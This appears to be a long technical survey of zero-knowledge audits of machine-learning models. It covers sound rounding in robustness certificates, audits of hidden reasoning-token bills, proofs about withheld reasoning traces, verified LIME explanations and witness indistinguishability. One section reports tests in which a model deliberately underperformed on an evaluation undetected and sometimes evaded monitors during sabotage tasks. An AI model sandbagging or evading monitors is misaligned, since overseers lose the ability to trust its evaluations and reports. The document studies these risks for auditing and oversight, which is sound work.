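Some properties, such as differential privacy, involve no test set. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in the training data, usually by adding random noise during training. A proof of it concerns data that the provider supplies, so fresh test cases from the auditor do not help. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so that the proof could check where every record came from, but they leave the design of such a system to future work.

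### Certifying every input near a given one

Testing a sample also reveals little about how a model handles small changes to the sampled cases. To explain local robustness, *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital that may want assurance that a misspelled symptom will not change a patient's predicted level of risk. A model is locally robust at an input if it makes the same prediction for every input within a set distance. There are far too many such inputs to test one by one, so a certifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all of them.

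Suppose the toy credit model puts an applicant in one of two classes by comparing two scores. The first score has weights 3 and 2, and the second has weights 1 and 5. An applicant with features 4 and 1 gets scores of 14 and 9. If each feature may change by up to 0.6, the first score lies between 11 and 17 and the second between 5.4 and 12.6. These intervals overlap, so they do not rule out a change of class.

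But the class never changes, because the first score minus the second is always between 2 and 8. Both scores depend on the same two features, and separate intervals miss this because they allow a feature to be low in one score and high in the other. The DeepZono method avoids the problem by recording how each number depends on the original changes. It writes the features as 4 + 0.6a and 1 + 0.6b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The scores become 14 + 1.8a + 1.2b and 9 + 0.6a + 3b, and their difference, 5 + 1.2a − 1.8b, is always at least 2.

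In a deep network the bounds loosen from layer to layer, so a certifier may fail to certify a robust network, but it must never certify one that isn't robust. Program verification specialists also call this requirement soundness, but it is a property of the certifier's calculation. A perfectly sound cryptographic proof can therefore show only that the provider correctly carried out an unsound calculation.

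### How rounding produces false certificates

Das, Baluta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Azkaban* that earlier zero-knowledge certificates were flawed because the certification methods assume exact real numbers, but a circuit has to round.

Suppose a circuit uses a scale factor of 10, so it stores 0.8 as 8 and 1.3 as 13. The predicted class's score can fall to 1.0 for some nearby inputs. A rival class's score can rise to 0.8·1.3 = 1.04, so the rival may win for some nearby inputs. The circuit multiplies 8 by 13 to get 104, then divides by 10 to return to the original scale. Rounding down or to the nearest whole number gives 10, which represents 1.0. The check that the rival never exceeds the predicted class therefore succeeds, and the provider can give a valid proof of robustness that the unrounded calculation does not support.

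Division causes the same problem. To bound a ReLU, a certifier can use a straight line that lies above the function over the range of possible inputs. If the inputs run from −2 to 1, the tightest such line rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1/3. With a scale factor of 10, the circuit rounds the slope to 0.3. At an input of 1, the line then reaches only 0.9 while the ReLU outputs 1, so the line is no longer an upper bound, and the error may carry through to every later layer.

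Ordinary software also rounds, but proof systems usually lose more precision. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built a system for proving inference, attribute the loss to fixed-point numbers. Unlike floating-point numbers, these keep a fixed number of digits after the decimal point.

### How Azkaban keeps the bounds valid

Azkaban applies interval arithmetic to the rounding itself. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026), which uses intervals to find unnecessary checks in circuits, calls a step locally sound if bounds that contain the true values before the step still contain them afterwards. If every step is locally sound, the final bounds also contain the true values, however many layers the network has.

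For rounding, this means that lower bounds must go down and upper bounds must go up. In the example above, the rival's upper bound of 104 has to become 11, and the prover can show this with

104 = 10·11 − r, with r between 0 and 9.

Here r is 6. The equation and the range check take about as little computation as those for rounding down. Since 11 is greater than 10, the comparison fails and the provider gets no certificate. Similarly, rounding the line's slope up to 0.4 keeps the line above the ReLU.

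Das and colleagues designed operators of this kind for division and for inner products, the sums of weights times inputs that make up most of a network. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban combines this interval analysis with DeepZono, so it tracks shared inputs and allows for rounding.

The operators also have to protect the weights. Near a given input, a ReLU may leave every possible value unchanged, set every value to zero, or do some of each, and a certifier handles these cases differently. If the proof used visibly different equations for each case, the auditor could see which neurons were active and so learn something about the weights. Azkaban's operators prevent this leak. Zhong and colleagues addressed a similar problem with smoother functions by replacing the separate cases with a single condition, that a certain product must not be negative, which looks the same to the auditor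 in every case.

### What sound rounding costs

Das and colleagues report that Azkaban is up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier protocol for certifying individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people alike. That earlier protocol was most likely *FairProof* (2024). Its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and it handles only networks of about 100 parameters. Azkaban also works on much larger networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Certification with sound rounding is therefore no slower than before, because the underlying method also improved so much.

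PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues built around a different certifier called CROWN, gives a better measure of the resources required. They report that it generates proofs faster than Azkaban and that the proofs are much smaller. For a network of 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took 226 seconds on one processor core to generate a 17-megabyte proof, which took about 10 seconds to check. These figures exclude the zero-knowledge protections, which the team expects to add only a small constant factor. Because the two systems use different certifiers, rounding probably explains only part of the difference in their performance.

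PANDA rounds down when it changes scale, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved its certificates sound. Instead, they tested the effect of rounding. With 14-bit numbers, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3 per cent, and PANDA certified every case that CROWN had certified. However, they tested no other cases, so the test could not have revealed a false certificate. The small differences are somewhat reassuring, but an auditor who needs a guarantee would have to choose Azkaban's slower proofs.

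Rounding outwards also makes a certifier reject some networks that are robust. Suppose a rival class's score can reach 0.92 and the predicted class's score never falls below 0.97. At a scale factor of 10, the first bound becomes 1.0 and the second 0.9, so the certificate fails. A larger scale factor would solve this, but the larger numbers it produces can slow down the proof, as they did in ZkAudit.

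Careful rounding in the certifier does not account for rounding errors in the network that customers use. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a certification method that involves no cryptography and found that the safety margin in its bounds was too small to absorb the network's rounding errors. A provider that certifies an exact or integer version of its model but serves a floating-point version would need a separate bound on the difference between the two.

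A robustness certificate also covers only one input and its neighbours, so a provider could pick a hundred easy inputs and show the auditor certificates for those. The protocol of Luck and colleagues addresses this by having the provider commit to the network, the auditor draw the inputs, and the provider prove how many of them it can certify. The count would underestimate the network's robustness, because certifiers fail on some robust inputs. At PANDA's speed, proofs for 1,000 inputs would take about 63 hours on one core, though the work could be split across many cores.

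## Auditing reasoning that providers withhold: CoIn

Many language models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and the largest providers keep this text secret along with the weights. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 they get no reasoning text at all unless they ask. OpenAI and Google also supply only summaries, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. (The guides cover GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, which are slightly older than the two companies' current models.)

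Providers withhold reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini print its full reasoning. OpenAI also did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought", according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Willison takes this to mean that the model should be free to reason about its rules in text that might itself break them.

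Providers send customers an encrypted copy of the trace, which customers return with their next message so that the model can continue from it (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, 2026). In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reported that researchers had recovered such encrypted traces. The provider must be able to decrypt the copy, so the trace is only as safe as the key and the systems that use it. A perfectly hiding commitment is consistent with every possible trace, so nobody, including the provider, can recover the trace from it. It therefore could not replace the encrypted copy, but an audit only needs the provider to commit to one trace.

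### Counting hidden tokens

Customers pay for the hidden tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a response from OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were hidden. It also cites a test run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. If the provider had overstated the hidden tokens in that run by 30 per cent, the customer would have overpaid by more than $12,000.

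Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed an audit for such bills. It has to catch a provider that simply reports a false number, and also one that pads the trace with cheap filler. The provider prepares for the audit as follows:

1. It divides the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. It runs every block, and every token by itself, through an embedding model. This is a small network that turns text into a list of numbers, 384 of them here, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor chooses the embedding model.
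3. It joins each token's list to its block's list to make a fingerprint, and hashes the fingerprint.
4. It combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, as in FlashProve, and gives the root to the auditor.

If a customer suspects a bill, the auditor asks for a random tenth of the fingerprints in some of the blocks, along with the hashes needed to recompute the root. A provider that reported 10,000 tokens for a trace of 2,624 would have no fingerprints for most of the extra positions. The check is less strict for smaller exaggerations because the provider pads the tree to a power of two by repeating the last hash. A trace of 2,624 tokens gets 4,096 positions, so a claim of 4,000 would still match the root, and the auditor would have to notice that the surplus fingerprints were identical.

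The second check looks for filler. Two small networks, which Sun and colleagues call matching heads, each compare two lists of numbers and give a score between 0 and 1 for how well they belong together. One of the inputs is the cosine similarity,

a·b / (|a||b|),

which is 24/25 for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), but 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). One matching head compares the opened tokens with their block, and the other compares the block with the visible answer. The auditor starts with 30 per cent of the blocks and stops as soon as the scores are good enough. Otherwise it opens another block, and if the trace still has not passed when no blocks remain, the auditor reports the provider for inflation. Stopping at the first pass spares an honest provider further exposure, but it also gives a dishonest one several chances.

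### How well the audit works

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on traces from the open model DeepSeek-R1, covering medicine, code, mathematics and general reasoning. With three fake tokens per real one, which would quadruple the customer's bill for reasoning, the better of their two decision rules detected up to 94.7 per cent of padded traces on average. Filler copied from the prompt, the trace or the answer was the hardest to detect, at 84.3 per cent. When only 10 per cent of the tokens were fake, CoIn detected the padding 40.1 per cent of the time. They argue that a provider has less to gain from such small inflation, which is true of a single bill, but 10 per cent on every bill would be a great deal of money.

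CoIn also makes mistakes when auditing honest providers. The matching head that compares blocks with answers rejected about 12 per cent of genuine blocks. Sun and colleagues gave these rejected blocks to a language model, which also classed 36.7 per cent of them as not supporting the answer. An honest provider whose trace fails the whole audit may have to clear itself by showing the customer the original text it wanted to keep secret.

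### What CoIn reveals and assumes

With 256-token blocks, an audit of an honest provider opens on average 38 per cent of the blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each, or just under 4 per cent of the trace. Anyone can identify these tokens from their fingerprints by running the whole vocabulary through the embedding model and looking for matches. The block's list of numbers also reveals roughly what the block is about. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to reconstruct hidden blocks from the opened tokens and from Wikipedia articles that resembled the block. The reconstructions shared little wording with the originals but kept much of their meaning, which might be all a competitor wants.

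The hashes can reveal more tokens because the published design adds no random salt to them. Each opened fingerprint comes with the hash of its neighbour, which is usually in the same block. The auditor already knows the block's list, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it can hash every possible neighbour until one matches. The next hash covers two tokens, so there are ten billion possibilities, which a GPU computing ten billion hashes a second could try in about a second. One opening can therefore expose four tokens. Opening a random tenth of a block would expose about 34 per cent of it, since 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, and the exposed share of the trace would rise from 4 to about 13 per cent. Adding a salt to each fingerprint would prevent this.

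CoIn therefore needs an auditor whom both sides trust, who also sees the prompt and the answer. It makes further assumptions about the provider:

- The provider agrees to take part and builds the tree.
- It runs the embedding model honestly. The auditor cannot recompute a block's list without reading the whole block, so a provider could invent one that resembles the answer.
- The text in the tree is the text that the model wrote before answering.
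- Any filler is recognisably irrelevant. Sun and colleagues tested copied and retrieved filler, but a provider could have a cheap model write plausible reasoning to order.

Wang and colleagues, who include several of CoIn's designers, conclude that hash-based checks give little assurance when the provider controls the whole process.

### PALACE: estimating the length

The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, PALACE, does not use the hidden trace at all during an audit. A small language model reads the prompt and the visible answer and estimates how many tokens the reasoning took. In training, the model's reward is

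1 − |estimate − true length| / true length,

or zero if this is negative. For a true length of 3,000, an estimate of 2,400 earns 0.8. A separate component sorts prompts by subject and selects a version of the estimator trained for that subject.

Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 33 per cent of the true length, so anything between about 2,000 and 4,000 counts here. PALACE was correct between 34 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and the size of the estimator, and did best on general questions. Individual errors partly cancel over many bills. One of the better estimators was off by 4.8 per cent in total on general questions and 16.7 per cent on medical ones, so a customer with thousands of bills could notice heavy padding but not slight padding.

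PALACE reveals nothing further about the trace under audit, but the provider must first release a set of complete traces for training. If a provider padded those traces the same way it padded its bills, the estimator would learn to include the padding in its estimates. The method also provides no information about what a trace contains.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does check the content. It divides a trace into segments and gives each auditor only a few. The auditors, which may be programs, language models or people, then vote. Each auditor still reads part of the secret text, and colluding auditors could piece together more of it.

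### The statement to prove

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would not need to read any of the trace. The statement would contain four public items: c, the commitment to the model; p, the prompt; a, the answer; and P, the policy that the trace has to satisfy. The witness would consist of the weights W, the trace T and the random numbers r, some of which went into the commitment while others selected the tokens. The relation R((c, p, a, P), (W, T, r)) equals 1 if all of these hold:

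- c is the commitment to W that results from r.
- The model with weights W, given p and the random choices in r, writes T and then a.
- P(T) = 1.

A very simple policy could forbid a certain token. Suppose the trace consists of tokens number 5, 9 and 2, and the policy forbids token 7. The circuit multiplies the differences:

(5 − 7)·(9 − 7)·(2 − 7) = 20.

The product is zero only if the trace contains the forbidden token. To show that it is not zero modulo 23, the prover supplies 15, and the circuit checks that 20·15 = 300 leaves remainder 1. No number would pass this check if the product were zero. The auditor does not see the 20 or the 15.

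A model can easily rephrase a forbidden idea, so a useful policy would probably need a classifier, a second network that labels the trace acceptable or unacceptable. A classifier is also a fixed computation, so a circuit can include it.

If the provider may choose the random choices r freely, it can generate traces until one passes the policy, and then send the customer the answer that follows it. This would take only ten attempts on average if nine out of ten traces broke the policy. Sable's remedy, a seed that depends on a number from the client, would prevent this. The provider should also commit to the trace when it sends the answer. Otherwise it could wait for an audit and then look for an acceptable trace that leads to the same answer, which would be easy if the answer were just "yes".

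If the relation also counted the tokens in T, the same proof would establish the number of tokens to bill, which CoIn and PALACE can only estimate. Filler from another source would fail the second check, because the committed model did not write it. The proof would still pass if the provider had trained the model to be long-winded.

Most of the components exist separately:

| Part of the statement | Available today |
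|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | Yes, in FlashProve and zkLLMPoT |
| Proof that the committed model wrote a text | Yes, in FlashProve, for up to 1,024 tokens and with a looser test for each token |
| Proof that the random choices were fair | In Sable, but without zero knowledge |
| Text that stays hidden from the verifier | Possible in principle, but FlashProve and Sable prove claims about replies that the customer can read |
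| Policy as a fixed rule or a classifier | Yes, if the classifier is small enough to prove |

No published system seems to prove the whole statement for a large reasoning model. One obstacle is the length of the reasoning traces. OpenAI states that its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, so FlashProve's window would hold only the shortest traces. Dividing a longer trace into separate windows would not be enough, because each token depends on all the text before it. Inference proofs also take more computation as the text gets longer.

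### What repeated audits give away

Even a complete system would leave some information exposed. The length of the trace is already public, since OpenAI and Google report the number of hidden tokens with each response. Customers can also estimate it from timing. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and the answer begins after 26 seconds, the trace has about 2,600 tokens. Anthropic says a model may skip the reasoning for a simple request, in which case the response contains no reasoning block, so the customer can tell that the model skipped it.

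A provider that wanted to hide the length would have to stop reporting it, delay its answers, and pad the circuit. An exact length of up to 32,768 tokens can carry 15 bits of information. If the provider always padded the circuit to a power of two, there would be only 16 possible sizes, which can carry at most 4 bits.

The auditor also learns the result of each audit and can combine the results to learn more, as with the two proved scores for the toy credit model. Suppose an auditor has a list of eight traces and knows that the true one is among them. It first asks for a proof that the true trace is one of the first four. If the answer is no, it asks about the fifth and sixth, and a third question identifies the trace. Each answer halves the list, so twenty audits can identify one trace among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Staying silent when the answer is no doesn't help the provider, because the auditor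 can infer the answer from the missing proof.

An auditor that can choose the policies freely does not need a list that includes the exact text of a long trace, which it would rarely have. It can ask whether the first token is in the first half of the vocabulary, then keep halving the range until it has identified one of 131,072 possible tokens with 17 questions. Reading a whole trace of 2,624 tokens would take 44,608 audits. This would be slow because of the time needed to generate the proofs, but an auditor interested in a single name or number might need only a few dozen audits.

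The obvious protection is to agree on the policies before the provider writes the trace and to limit the number of audits per trace. The provider can also combine twenty policies in one proof that reveals only whether the trace passes all of them. Expected results reveal little. If 99 per cent of traces pass, the result conveys about 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit for a question whose two answers are equally likely.

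### Whether the trace explains the answer

A safety auditor would want to use the policy test to find out why the model gave its answer. This works only if the trace reflects what drove the answer, and a model may leave its actual reasons out. Still, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading traces can expose misbehaviour far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

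OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports tests of this in GPT-6 Astra. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When the testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages coded into ordinary text. These tests show what the model can do under instruction, but not how often its traces mislead in normal use. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

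A provider could have produced a valid proof of the hidden-trace statement for one of the evaluations that Astra deliberately failed. The committed model wrote both the trace and the answer, and the trace would have passed a policy check for signs of deliberate failure. A proof about a trace can therefore show that a particular model wrote a text with certain properties before it answered, but not that the text contains the model's reasons.

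A provider could prove a little more by running the model again with changed inputs. For example, it could remove the trace and prove that the committed model gives a different answer, which would show that the trace affected the result. If the auditor suspected that a hint in the prompt had decided the answer, the provider could prove what the model answers without the hint. If the answer changed and the trace never mentioned the hint, the trace had omitted something that affected the answer. Each test requires proving another run of the model and covers only a cause that the auditor has thought of.

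## Proving an explanation of a confidential model: ExpProof

Regulations such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require a firm to explain its decision on a loan or job application. The models that score these applications usually produce no reasoning trace, so the firm computes an explanation afterwards. An applicant who suspects discrimination may use that explanation in court, which gives the firm a motive to provide one that nobody can contest.

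*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a bank with a secret model could cheat when explaining a decision. The bank could explain a different model from the one that made the decision, choose settings that make a discriminatory decision look harmless, or ignore the explanation method. In the paper's system, also called ExpProof, the bank commits to its model and proves in zero knowledge that it computed the explanation from that model by an agreed method.

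### How LIME explains a decision

The agreed method is a version of LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum of the features:

1. It draws random points near the input.
2. It runs the model on each point.
3. It fits a linear model to the outputs, usually giving more weight to the points closest to the input.
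4. It reports the features with the largest weights.

The fit in step 3 uses LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the size of the weights. The penalty pushes many of the weights to zero.

The toy credit model is already linear, so LIME would find its weights of 3 and 2 from almost any sample, apart from a slight reduction due to the penalty. For other models, the result can depend on the sample. Suppose a bank gives every applicant a debt risk and a neighbourhood risk. Its secret model takes the larger of the two as the applicant's score, and the bank rejects anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with 4 on both asks for an explanation. Two possible samples of three points are:

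| | Points (debt, neighbourhood) | Scores | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | (5, 4), (4, 3), (5, 3) | 5, 4, 5 | 1·debt + 0·neighbourhood |
| Second sample | (4, 5), (3, 4), (3, 5) | 5, 4, 5 | 0·debt + 1·neighbourhood |

Both linear models fit their samples perfectly. The first explanation attributes the decision to the applicant's debts and the second to the neighbourhood, although the bank followed the method correctly each time. With hundreds of points, both weights would be near 1/2, but if the bank reported only the larger one, which one it reported would still depend on chance. A bank that preferred to blame debts and could redraw the sample would have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting that explanation within ten attempts.

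This instability also occurs with real data. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same patient record and model. The model was a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 points and reported five features, but only three appeared consistently, and their order varied. *Green LIME* (2025) describes instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME.

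An auditor has little chance of catching a provider that picks the explanation it likes best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations describing a change that would have reversed the decision. In its fictional example, a bank tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she needed a higher income and two more years of work. The bank does not mention that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

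Hinns and colleagues then tested a provider that hid such cases by never changing sensitive features. The usual measures of an explanation's quality, such as how many features have to change, did not reliably expose the cheating, because changing the random seed often made more difference than the cheating did. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the cheating provider's explanations needed fewer changes on average than the honest ones. An auditor who reruns the stated procedure with the stated seed learns only that this seed can produce the reported explanation, and the provider may have tried fifty others first. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy determine the seeds, so that the provider cannot choose them.

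### Who controls the sample

In ExpProof, the bank and the customer determine the sample together. The bank first picks a random number, r_p, and publishes commitments to it and to the model's weights. The customer later sends the input to be explained and another random number, r_v. Poseidon, a hash function, then generates the sample from a key, k, which is the sum of the two numbers.

For example, suppose the numbers are added modulo 23. The bank has committed to 9 and the customer sends 17, so the key is 26, which is 3 modulo 23. The bank might prefer the sample that key 8 produces, but it would have had to commit to 14 to get it, and it can no longer change its commitment. If r_v is random, all 23 keys are equally likely, whatever number the bank committed to.

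The bank's number, r_p, protects the bank in the same way. A customer who wanted evidence of discrimination might prefer a sample that leads to an explanation giving the neighbourhood as the reason. If the customer knew r_p, they could try different values of r_v until the hash function produced such a sample. The commitment therefore has to hide r_p as well as bind the bank to it.

The bank turns a hash into sample points by splitting it into small numbers. For example, 27 = 3 + 2·4 + 1·16, which gives 3, 2 and 1. The bank subtracts 2 from each and adds the results, 1, 0 and −1, to three of the applicant's features. The circuit checks that the sum is correct and that each number lies between 0 and 3. A table can then convert these evenly spread numbers to ones that follow a bell curve, so that most points fall close to the input.

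The protocol fixes the sample for one request, but a bank could still claim a system failure and ask the customer to send a new request. In the toy case, one retry would raise the bank's chance of blaming debts from 1/2 to 3/4. Customers could also ask several times and take only the most damaging explanation to court. Allowing one request per decision, with a public record of r_v, would address both problems. The customer also has to generate r_v independently, because the bank would control both numbers if its app generated r_v.

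### What the bank proves

The statement contains the input, the decision, the explanation, r_v and the two commitments. The witness contains the weights, r_p, the model's outputs on the sample and the full linear model. The relation equals 1 if all of these hold:

- The weights and r_p match their commitments.
- The committed model makes the stated decision.
- The sample comes from the hashes of r_p + r_v.
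- The committed model gives the stated output at every point in the sample.
- The linear model is close to the best possible fit.
- The explanation lists the linear model's largest weights.

The fourth check prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. It also accounts for much of the work, since a sample of 300 points requires proving 300 runs of the model in addition to the decision.

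The fifth check would be expensive if the circuit had to search for the best fit. Yadav and colleagues avoid this by having the bank find the solution outside the circuit and prove that it is good enough. Suppose the sample has one point, with a feature value of 1 and a model output of 3, and the penalty is the size of the weight w. LASSO then minimises

P(w) = (w − 3)²/2 + |w|.

Every LASSO problem has a dual, a second problem whose value can never exceed the minimum of the first. Here it is

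D(v) = −v²/2 − 3v, for v between −1 and 1.

If the bank reports w = 2.1 and supplies v = −1, the circuit calculates P = 2.505 and D = 2.5. No weight can bring P below 2.5, so the reported weight gives a value of P within 0.005 of the minimum. The difference between P and D is the duality gap. If the bank reported w = 3, P would be 3, and no permitted v would reduce the gap below 0.5.

ExpProof accepts any solution whose gap is below a public limit, because a circuit that works with rounded numbers may be unable to represent the exact optimum. If the limit were 0.01, any weight between about 1.86 and 2.14 would pass in this example, although the best weight is 2. If a second, unrelated feature had a best weight of 2.05, the bank could reverse the order of the two features by reporting 2.1 for the first. The limit must therefore be small enough that the bank cannot reorder features that matter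 to the customer.

The bank also must not choose the other settings, such as how far the points may lie from the input, after seeing the results. In ExpProof, these settings are public or the bank commits to them in advance. A bank that can choose them could still look for values that tend to produce harmless explanations, so it would be safer for a regulator or an industry standard to set them.

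### Cost and fidelity

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public fairness datasets: Adult, with 14 features, and two credit datasets, with 20 and 23. They trained small neural networks, with two layers of 16 hidden units, and random forests of five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Each explanation used 300 sample points and listed five features.

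ExpProof also introduces BorderLIME for applicants far from the boundary between acceptance and rejection. If the model rejects all 300 nearby points, the best linear model gives no feature any weight, and the explanation is empty. BorderLIME first searches in a few random directions for a point where the decision changes, then samples around that point. The directions come from the same hashes, so the bank cannot choose them.

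The following averages are for samples from a bell curve, with every point counting equally in the fit:

| Model and method | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 kilobytes |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 kilobytes |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 kilobytes |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 kilobytes |

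The measurements come from a server with 64 processors, though the program did not explicitly divide the work among them. A few minutes is short compared with the time a bank normally takes to answer a complaint. But these networks have fewer than a thousand parameters, and proving the 301 model runs takes longer for larger models. At FlashProve's measured speed, one GPU would need about 47 minutes to prove 301 requests to Llama 4 Maverick.

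To measure fidelity, Yadav and colleagues drew 1,000 new points near each input and counted how often the linear model and the original model made the same prediction. The versions of LIME they compared did about equally well, so leaving out the extra weight for nearby points saved work with little loss of fidelity. BorderLIME was as faithful as standard LIME, and sometimes more so. Increasing the sample from 300 to 5,000 points improved fidelity throughout, but would require proving nearly 17 times as many model runs.

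These results come from tests, and a customer's proof does not include the fidelity of their own explanation. The relation could be extended so that the bank also proves the model's outputs on another 1,000 points from the same hashes and reports the share that agree with the explanation. The bank would then have to prove about four times as many model runs.

ExpProof uses halo2 with KZG commitments, as ZkAudit does, so its soundness depends on the same assumptions. Yadav and colleagues prove that the exchange reveals nothing about the weights beyond the public values, such as the decision and the explanation.

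### What the explanation reveals

An explanation can reveal a lot about the model even when the proof is zero-knowledge. If the toy bank explained a score from its linear credit model, LIME would report weights of about 3 and 2, which would give the customer nearly the whole model. One explanation would reveal less of a larger model, but a competitor could collect many.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It finds that explanations make a model easier to copy and can help an attacker work out whether a person's record was in the training data. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes one such attack, Autolycus, which starts with a few inputs and changes the features that LIME or the related method SHAP ranks highest. The attacker records the model's outputs and trains a copy on them. A bank could slow this attack by limiting requests and naming the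 main features without their weights. If the bank had to keep the explanation secret, it would need a witness-indistinguishable proof, which conceals which explanation it used.

### When a correct explanation misleads

A correctly computed explanation can still describe the model badly, just as a genuine reasoning trace can omit the model's reasons. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked what a recipient can safely conclude from an explanation. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible that would have made the known decision. An explanation is informative if ruling out the models that do not fit it also rules out at least one previously possible combination of predictions on other inputs.

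They proved that several common kinds of explanation fail this test when the model may be arbitrarily complex. One is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the input. A complex model can have any gradient at one point and change direction immediately beyond it. Günther and colleagues regard LIME as a variant of the gradient, and a similar argument applies to it directly. A sufficiently complex model could match all 300 sampled outputs and behave in any way elsewhere. An applicant who reads that debt was the main reason, pays off a loan and applies again is relying on the model being fairly simple.

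The gradient becomes informative if the recipient knows that it cannot change too quickly between inputs. A bank could provide such information with a second proof, such as one that bounds how sharply its model can change near the applicant. Certifiers such as Azkaban and PANDA already compute related bounds in zero knowledge, but nobody seems to have combined them with an explanation.

A dishonest bank can also build a model to mislead LIME. Many of the points LIME samples look unlike real applicants, such as by having 2.4 children. The model can detect these points and give them fair decisions while it discriminates against real people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP consistently gave fair-looking explanations for models of this kind. ExpProof would certify these explanations because the committed model does give those outputs.

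Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest closing it with a proof of training. In many such attacks, the developer adds a term to the training objective that rewards harmless explanations, and a proof that the bank used an approved objective would rule this out. But a proof of training does not protect against a bank that instead adds artificial applicants with fair decisions to the training data.

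## Two sufficient grounds for one decision: witness indistinguishability

ExpProof hides the bank's model but publishes the explanation, which a lender may also need to keep secret. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan if the applicant has unpaid debts or appears on a register of suspected fraudsters. If the lender named its ground, a real fraudster would learn that they were under suspicion. The lender therefore offers an auditor a proof that at least one of the two grounds applies, without revealing which.

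If both grounds apply, the statement has two valid witnesses, and the auditor should not be able to tell which one the lender used. This property is called witness indistinguishability. Feige and Shamir defined it, along with the related property of witness hiding, in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* (1990).

### How it differs from zero knowledge and witness hiding

The verifier's view of an exchange consists of all the messages and the verifier's own random choices. A protocol is witness-indistinguishable if, for any two valid witnesses w₁ and w₂ of the same statement, the view when the prover uses w₁ is indistinguishable from the view when it uses w₂. This must hold even if the verifier breaks the rules and even if it knows both witnesses. An auditor who knows that the applicant has debts and is on the fraud register still cannot tell which fact the lender relied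 on.

The definition compares two real exchanges, so it needs no simulator. Feige and Shamir show that every zero-knowledge protocol is witness indistinguishable. A zero-knowledge protocol's simulator never receives a witness, so its output cannot depend on one. The views with w₁ and w₂ are each indistinguishable from the simulated view, so they are indistinguishable from each other.

A witness-indistinguishable protocol need not be zero-knowledge. According to *Witness-Indistinguishability and SZK Arguments for NP* (Rosen, 2019), a protocol is witness-indistinguishable exactly when a simulator with unlimited computing power can imitate the verifier's view. Such a simulator could find a witness by brute force, so a good imitation does not show that the real exchange revealed nothing.

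Nassar and Ramachandran (2025), in *Quantum Statistical Witness Indistinguishability*, point out that the definition makes sense only for a prover with limited computing power. A prover that could find every witness could always send the first one in alphabetical order. Its message would not depend on the witness it started with, so the protocol would be witness-indistinguishable, but the verifier would receive a complete witness. A lender that can check both registers is in a similar position. It could always name debts when the applicant has any, which would conceal which ground its own file listed but reveal the debts.

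Witness hiding rules this out. The verifier cannot finish the exchange with a complete valid witness that it could not have computed beforehand. Feige and Shamir stress that witness hiding protects only complete witnesses. A protocol could reveal most of a reasoning trace and still be witness hiding, as long as nobody could feasibly guess the rest.

| Property | What the verifier cannot do | If there is only one witness | Many proofs in parallel |
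|---|---|---|---|
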